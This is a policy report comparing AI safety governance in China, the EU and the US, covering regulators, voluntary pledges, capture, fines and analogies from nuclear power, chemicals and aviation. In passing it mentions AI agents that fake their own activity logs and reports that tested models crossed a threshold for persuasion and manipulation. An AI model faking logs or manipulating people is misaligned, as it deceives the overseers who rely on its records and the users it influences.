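The regulator gets much of its technical advice from TC260, a standards committee whose members include companies and universities. The committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, covers loss of control over AI and AI help with weapons. The framework is guidance and does not bind developers.

In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and has no known right to test a company's model before release. Foreign governments looking for a Chinese institute have therefore found a partner more for discussion than for testing.

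The Shanghai laboratory has done work closer to AISI's. In July 2025, with the consultancy Concordia AI, it published a framework that sets "yellow lines", which are early-warning thresholds, and "red lines", which a model must not cross. Its researchers then tested recent Chinese and foreign models. None crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the researchers could not rule out that models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Those models are now well out of date, but the method still matters because a Chinese laboratory with state support had adopted much the same idea of a threshold as Western developers.

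### How far companies shape the rules

Chinese companies influence the rules. The April 2023 draft of the interim measures required a model's output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee, and gave providers three months to retrain a model so that it would not repeat a prohibited answer. After companies, academics and other ministries commented, the final version asked for effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month limit and added the exemption for research. It isn't possible to tell how much the companies contributed to these changes, because the economic ministries also wanted a lighter rule.

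| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| How companies take part | Comments on drafts, standards committees, an alliance run by a state institute | Comments and workshops for the code of practice | Negotiations over the accord and the federal review; their own frameworks under state law |
| What they can refuse | The alliance's commitments, at least formally | The code, but not the AI Act | The accord and the federal review, but not state law |
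| Approval before launch | Yes, for most public chatbots | No | No, though export controls can stop a model |
| What the public can read | The rules and the list of approved services | The act, the code and some company summaries | The accord and company frameworks, but not the federal review framework |

American companies have the most influence, since they write many of the commitments. European rules give companies a say over the details of existing duties. Chinese companies also seem to have a real say over details, but they negotiate with a regulator that can keep their products off the market, and they can't easily complain in public if they lose.

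### Official talks between the US and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology industry. The two sides issued no joint statement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated that principle to the Security Council in November 2026.

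The Lima agreement was valuable, but it was easier to reach than a protocol for frontier models would be. Neither president had to reveal what his country's systems could do, and neither wanted to hand AI the decision to use nuclear weapons. An agreement to test models for hacking or biological risk would require each side to show the other something about its most advanced technology, or to trust a third party to examine it.

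CAISI and AISI already test Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3 without an agreement. Chinese institutes can't do the same with the leading American models, because American developers keep the weights secret. The Chinese government therefore has less independent evidence about American models than the US government has about Chinese ones, and more reason to doubt what American developers report about their own safety.

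## Formal and informal arrangements compared

Any agreement between Washington and Beijing on testing AI models would probably be informal, because neither government would let a foreign court enforce it. Within one country, legislators can require developers to act, and many arrangements fall between a voluntary request and a legal requirement. Political scientists grade a rule by its obligation (whether it is legally binding), its precision (how exactly it defines the duty) and its delegation (whether a third party applies it and settles disputes). A rule can be strong in one of these respects and weak in the others.

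| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None | Low | The companies themselves |
| Review under EO 14409 | None | Unknown to the public | The NSA director and other officials |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | High for deadlines, low for safety thresholds | The state's attorney general, through the courts |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Low for safety duties | The European Commission, subject to the EU courts |
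| EU code of practice | None of its own | High | The AI Office |
| China's filing system | Binding | High, with numerical pass marks | The internet regulator |

In Europe, the act binds every provider but does not specify how long an evaluation should take. The code complements it by suggesting 20 business days, though the code is not binding by itself.

### Speed and revision against stability

Informal arrangements are much faster to set up. The signatories of the White House accord had dates for all four layers of control within ten weeks. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

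Informal arrangements are also easier to change. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, give this as one reason governments choose non-binding agreements with each other when they are unsure whether today's rules will suit them later. That uncertainty is greater for frontier AI than for most subjects of treaties. For example, few people drafting a law in 2023 would have thought to cover agents that fake their own activity logs.

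However, a company that can revise a promise quickly can also weaken it, as several did with their promise to hold back unsafe models. Stable rules also have commercial value, because a company that spends a year building a testing laboratory wants the tests to count when the laboratory is finished. A think-tank expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, listed among companies' aims "regulatory certainty, that regulations don't just fluctuate every second".

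Legislators can get some of the benefits of both formal and informal arrangements by setting the duty in statute and letting an agency update the technical details. The agency still has to use that power, and as of late July 2026 the European Commission had not yet updated the computing threshold in the EU AI Act.

### Private candour against public accountability

A model with fewer safeguards is both dangerous and commercially valuable, so a developer will lend one to an institute more readily if the testers keep what they learn confidential.

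American courts have accepted this reasoning. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a campaign group sought reports that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that inspects nuclear plants, had voluntarily given the regulator. The federal appeals court in Washington let the regulator keep them secret, partly because INPO might otherwise have stopped sharing them.

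Secrecy was easier to defend in the nuclear power industry because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspected the plants and published its own findings, so the public had another way to learn about a badly run reactor. With unreleased AI models, the confidential test may be the only one anyone outside the company runs.

Informal arrangements also offer limited protection for confidential information. Under EO 14409, companies that join a cybersecurity clearinghouse would share software flaws with the government. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned companies considering joining that a litigant could later subpoena the data. A 2015 federal law on sharing cyber threats might protect them, but only for information it covers. A company that wants firm protection for what it tells officials therefore needs a statute, which weakens the case for keeping the whole arrangement informal.

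### Expertise against capture

Officials need help from people who have built frontier models to write sensible rules for them, and most of those people work for the developers. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that this dependence makes regulatory capture more likely in AI, where the technology changes quickly and the companies know much more than their regulators.

Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad laws that no company wanted and good laws that companies helped to write.

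The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with specialists in AI policy from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewees most often mentioned agenda-setting (15 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) and control of the information that reaches officials (9).

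Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none. The older economic theory predicts the opposite, that established companies will seek strict rules to keep newcomers out. The interviews record what informed people feared in early 2024, before SB 53 and the accord. They can't show how much influence the companies had.

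A larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common types were attempts to shape the debate and to get around existing law, such as privacy and copyright rules. Companies and their allies most often justified these attempts by arguing that regulation stifles innovation.

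Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure the extent of capture. News articles also over-represent disputes, because routine meetings where an engineer corrects an official's mistake are rarely reported. The researchers cite the European code as a case of dilution because its human rights protections had become optional by the end. This describes the third draft better than the final text, which restored part of that protection.

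Groups other than technology companies could also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI agency would attract pressure from teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose work AI threatens. It adds that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. A strong agency could therefore protect existing professions instead of the public. The objection is serious for an agency that licenses every use of AI, but weaker for one that tests a few models for hacking and biological risks, in which teachers and lawyers have little professional stake.

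A formal regulator can lose its independence from the companies it oversees, but a voluntary text can give companies even more control. The watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (1999) wrote that many observers thought the nuclear industry had captured the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had let important safety problems drag on for years. The public saw no drafts of the White House accord, whereas the European Commission published three drafts of its code, so critics could see discrimination move down the list of risks and complain before the text was final.

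*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposed a remedy called tripartism, in which public interest groups get the same information as the regulator, a seat in the negotiations and the right to sue. For frontier models, these groups would need staff with security clearances and technical skill, and money that does not come from developers. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for similar reasons.

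### Wide participation against enforceability

Governments and companies often sign non-binding commitments that they would reject as law. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration while rejecting global governance of AI, and China's Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments alongside American developers.

Within its own territory, a law covers more companies than a pledge because it also binds those that would never have volunteered. Meta refused to sign the European code, but the AI Act still binds it. Pledges have the advantage across borders because no legislature can bind every company.

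How well an arrangement works also depends on its task. A scheme for sharing information about jailbreaks benefits from many members and needs little enforcement. Developers that hold back a profitable model lose revenue, however, and adding signatories to an agreement does not reduce that loss. A pledge may attract everyone because keeping it requires no sacrifice.

### Equal rules against burdens on small companies

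Identical rules would favour the largest developers because compliance has fixed costs, such as hiring evaluators and lawyers. If these come to $5 million a year, they take 0.01% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion and 10% from one that earns $50 million.

California mostly avoids this by reserving its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. A company just above that line could probably afford the same programme, which would take 1% of its revenue. But a model's danger does not depend on its developer's income, and a small company with cheap training methods could build one that is very good at hacking. Legislators could cover such a company without bankrupting it by basing the duty to test on the model's capability and having the government pay for the tests.

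Informal arrangements can put small companies at a disadvantage. A start-up can read a published law and challenge an unfair decision under it, but it may not know what the unpublished federal review framework requires.

### When a fine is large enough to deter

Suppose a company gains G by skipping a safeguard. Officials catch it with probability p and fine it F, so it loses pF on average. The fine alone deters the company only if pF is greater than G.

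A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would face a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation in California and a maximum fine of 3% of revenue, or $1.5 billion, in the EU. The table shows how high the chance of being caught must be for each penalty to deter a violation.

| Gain from skipping the safeguard | California, $1 million | EU, $1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 0.007% |
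| $500,000 | 50% | 0.03% |
| $10 million | Never deters | 0.7% |
| $100 million | Never deters | 6.7% |
| $1 billion | Never deters | 67% |
| $2 billion | Never deters | Never deters |

A gain near $100 million is realistic. If a new model adds 10% to this company's revenue, each week on the market brings in about $96 million in sales, though less in profit. A safeguard that delays the launch by a week would lose the company sales worth nearly a hundred times California's maximum penalty.

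If officials catch one violation in five, the expected fine for skipping the safeguard is $200,000 in California and $300 million in the EU. California could count several violations, but it would need to prove about 480 to offset $96 million at that detection rate. The EU figure assumes the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed only a tenth of that, it would have to catch the company about 64% of the time to offset the same amount.

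The calculation leaves out most of what a company fears, including cancelled contracts and lawsuits from accident victims. Let R stand for lost business if the company is caught, L for damages after an accident, and a for the extra chance of an accident without the safeguard. The company then has reason to keep the safeguard if p(F + R) + aL is greater than G.

If, for illustration, p is 20%, R is $400 million, a is 1% and L is $5 billion, skipping the safeguard in California would cost about $130 million on average. That is more than the $96 million gain, but only $200,000 of the cost would come from the state's penalty. SB 53 may therefore deter a large developer mainly through what it reveals. A finding that a company broke its own published framework would help a plaintiff in court and worry a hospital about to sign a contract with the company.

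These other costs don't reliably deter violations. Many customers never hear about a violation, and a start-up with few assets can't pay $5 billion. An executive who rushes a launch may also bear little of the loss, since a court may award damages years after the executive has left. A company that stands to gain $2 billion has an incentive to break even the European rules if it expects only a fine, so the Commission's power to withdraw a model matters.

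### Evidence from chemicals, nuclear power and aviation

The chemical industry provides the best-measured test of a voluntary scheme. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the whole industry's reputation suffered. Favourable opinion of it in the United States fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade association started Responsible Care, which required members to adopt more than 100 management practices. Members set their own targets and graded their own progress, and by the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

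In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the toxic emissions reports that federal law required from plants, which covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. For each year and branch of the industry, they estimated the normal emissions for a plant of a given size, then measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

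Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, so membership may not have slowed improvement, but they found no sign that it helped.

Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully, and the statistical models explained little of the variation from year to year. Even so, the study gives reason not to judge a scheme by its industry's overall progress. Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and without figures for non-members the association could have claimed the credit. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) had already identified collective-action problems in the programme in Australia, since a company shares in the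 industry's better reputation whether or not it spends anything to earn it.

Frontier developers share this incentive, since the public may blame all of them for one company's accident. Like Responsible Care, their safety frameworks prescribe procedures and let each company set its own limits. But no law makes developers report anything comparable to pounds of arsenic, so a similar study of AI would be very difficult.

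Nuclear operators created a stronger scheme in 1979, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) lists a severe loss of public trust and 97 cancelled plants among the industry's troubles in that era. INPO sends experienced operators to inspect every plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) credits self-regulation with a surprising improvement in safety.

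Rees's evidence is a detailed case study with no comparison group, because every American nuclear operator had joined. The government also tightened its own rules after the accident, which makes the two effects hard to separate. American reactors ran at about 56% of their capacity in 1980 and 88% in 2000, but this measures reliability directly and safety only indirectly.

INPO succeeded partly because a federal law makes the operators share the cost of a very large accident at any plant, an arrangement the blogger Devanney calls "a suicide pact". Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, also cite the small number of companies, the limited competition between them and the regulator's power to punish. INPO twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant, and the Commission ordered one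 shutdown.

AI also has few leading developers, but they compete fiercely and do not pay for each other's accidents. Congress could make them share the damages. If six developers had to split the damages from a $12 billion catastrophe equally, each would owe $2 billion and would have a strong reason to inspect the other five. An equal share might bankrupt small developers, so the shares would have to depend on size.

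Aviation offers a model for reporting near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

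NASA's voluntary reporting system has received more than two million reports, which shows that people will use it. But nobody can say how many crashes it has prevented, because radar, training and aircraft improved at the same time. The reports also can't show how common a mistake is, since nobody knows how many pilots made it and didn't report it.

Aviation's system of confidential reporting should suit AI developers, because they also have many near misses and share similar weaknesses. The main difficulty is anonymity, since a description of an unusual agent may reveal which of five companies it came from, whereas a report from one of thousands of airline pilots is hard to trace. Confidential reporting can also rest on formal rules, as it does in aviation, where an FAA regulation generally bars the agency from using these reports to punish the people who filed them.

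| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Aviation reporting | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few companies | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| One accident hurts everyone's reputation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Companies share the cost of an accident | No | Yes | No | No |
| Strong competition | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A regulator stands behind the scheme | No | Yes | Yes | In the EU, and partly in the US |
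| Outsiders can measure the results | Yes | Partly | Partly | Rarely |

Frontier AI has the shared reputation that led all three industries to act, but it lacks most of the conditions that made INPO work.

### Does the threat of compulsion help?

Many scholars think companies regulate themselves well only when they fear that the government will otherwise regulate them. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert argued in 2008 that the first steps towards legislation prompt an industry to act. AI companies signed the White House pledges in 2023 partly to forestall or shape a law, which fits this argument.

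*Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer 2012) describes a case in which a threat had the opposite effect. In 1997, companies that combined road and rail transport reached a preliminary agreement on a standard European shipping container that would have carried up to 33 pallets instead of 25. In 2003, the European Commission tried to speed things up by hinting that it might require companies to use the standard or pay them to do so, but it refused to explain how.

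Barge, road and sea transport companies had mostly ignored the work, but now feared that the standard might become compulsory. They joined the process to change or stop the standard, and the consensus collapsed. Opponents also lobbied the European Parliament and the member states. The Commission withdrew its plan in 2008, leaving Europe with many incompatible containers.

Meyer drew on 18 interviews but studied only one industry, and a container standard creates clearer winners and losers than a test for biological risk does. The case still shows how a threat can disrupt a voluntary process, which could also happen in AI. If developers expect the government to turn the standards under the accord into law, those who sell open models will want a say, and agreement will take longer. The result might be fairer, because the first group in Meyer's case had designed a container that suited its own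 business.

The June 2026 order differed from other threats because officials had carried it out. Afterwards, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access, and other developers went through reviews that no law required. Some might have agreed anyway, since EO 14409 was already in force, but seeing a competitor lose its best products for more than two weeks probably had some influence.

A threat encourages cooperation only if cooperating makes punishment less likely. Suppose a shutdown would cost a developer $1 billion, and officials would order one 30% of the time if the developer refused to cooperate and 5% of the time if it cooperated. Cooperating would then save the developer an expected $250 million. If officials shut down cooperative developers 25% of the time, it would save only $50 million. Anthropic let the government test Fable before the launch and still lost the model,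 which leads other developers to expect less protection from cooperating.

Ayres and Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation explains what was missing. A regulator starts with persuasion, moves up through warnings, civil penalties and criminal charges to the loss of a licence, and comes back down when the company complies. Few companies reach the last step, but all of them know it exists. *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (Braithwaite, 1990) stresses that regulators can "speak softly when they carry big sticks" only if they also have a hierarchy of lesser sanctions.

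In June, American officials went from a phone call to an export ban in about a day. They had few measures in between, and Anthropic had no published rule showing which step came next. California has the opposite problem, because SB 53 sets modest penalties and gives the state no power to withdraw a model. The European Commission comes closest to the theory. It can request documents, test the model, order a correction, impose a fine and finally remove the model from the market, though it has not yet used the more severe of these powers against a general-purpose model.

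The June order made it harder for companies to refuse voluntary review or plan for it. Officials could remove much of the uncertainty and keep most of the pressure by publishing what triggers each sanction and how a company can get it lifted.

Even without such threats, a voluntary scheme can become compulsory in practice. Ropes & Gray observed that a scheme tends to become the accepted standard of care when most of an industry joins it. A court could then treat staying out as evidence of negligence. This might happen with the federal review, but a judge would struggle to apply a standard that the government keeps secret.

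### Mixed designs and the bills in Congress

Most current proposals combine a legal duty with a private or voluntary element, as the EU does with its AI Act and code of practice. Drafters can revise a code faster than a statute, but they cannot use a code to fill a gap in the statute, which is the problem in the EU's dispute over accidents during testing.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a related design called enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules, a regulator approves them, and breaking them is an offence. SB 53 requires developers to write their own frameworks and penalises them for breaking them, but it doesn't require a regulator's approval. A Californian developer can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. A regulator with the power to reject weak frameworks could prevent this, but it would need enough experts to judge each one, and AI companies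 could pay most of those experts more.

Licensed private auditors would ease that shortage. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers. Developers that chose to join would get protection from some lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. This would encourage developers to join, but it would also remove part of the liability that deters companies when fines are small. Auditors might also compete for clients by being lenient. The government would still need its own experts to check the auditors' work and revoke licences.

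The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, serve as assessors under EO 14409, so that developers would not pay for assessments. At present the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services after an outside assessment. NIST would publish the qualifications for trusted partners.

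This plan protects the review from developers' influence better than from politicians', because the centres depend on government contracts. It would also lengthen a process that companies already find slow. However, the administration could probably adopt much of it without waiting for Congress, which is a great practical advantage.

Three federal proposals would go further than voluntary review:

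| Proposal | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developers of advanced models take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deployment | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025, not enacted |
| Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) | Evaluation of certain models before deployment | Introduced in the House in 2025, not enacted |
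| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Transparency, assessment and security testing for frontier models | Discussion draft as of July 2026 |

The Risk Evaluation Act, from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the closest to a licence. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. At the minimum rate, 96 days of penalties would cancel the gain from launching a week early in the earlier example, though the bill would also make the deployment illegal.

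The Congressional Research Service cites the Civil Rights Act and the discussion draft as examples of how Congress could mandate or structure testing. The Civil Rights Act mainly addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and housing, so it would do little about models that can hack or help make weapons. The discussion draft deals with frontier models directly.

A federal law could also weaken existing duties. In March 2026 the White House recommended a single national standard for AI, which could displace SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Developers would then have one set of rules instead of several, but a weak standard would remove duties they already have. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.
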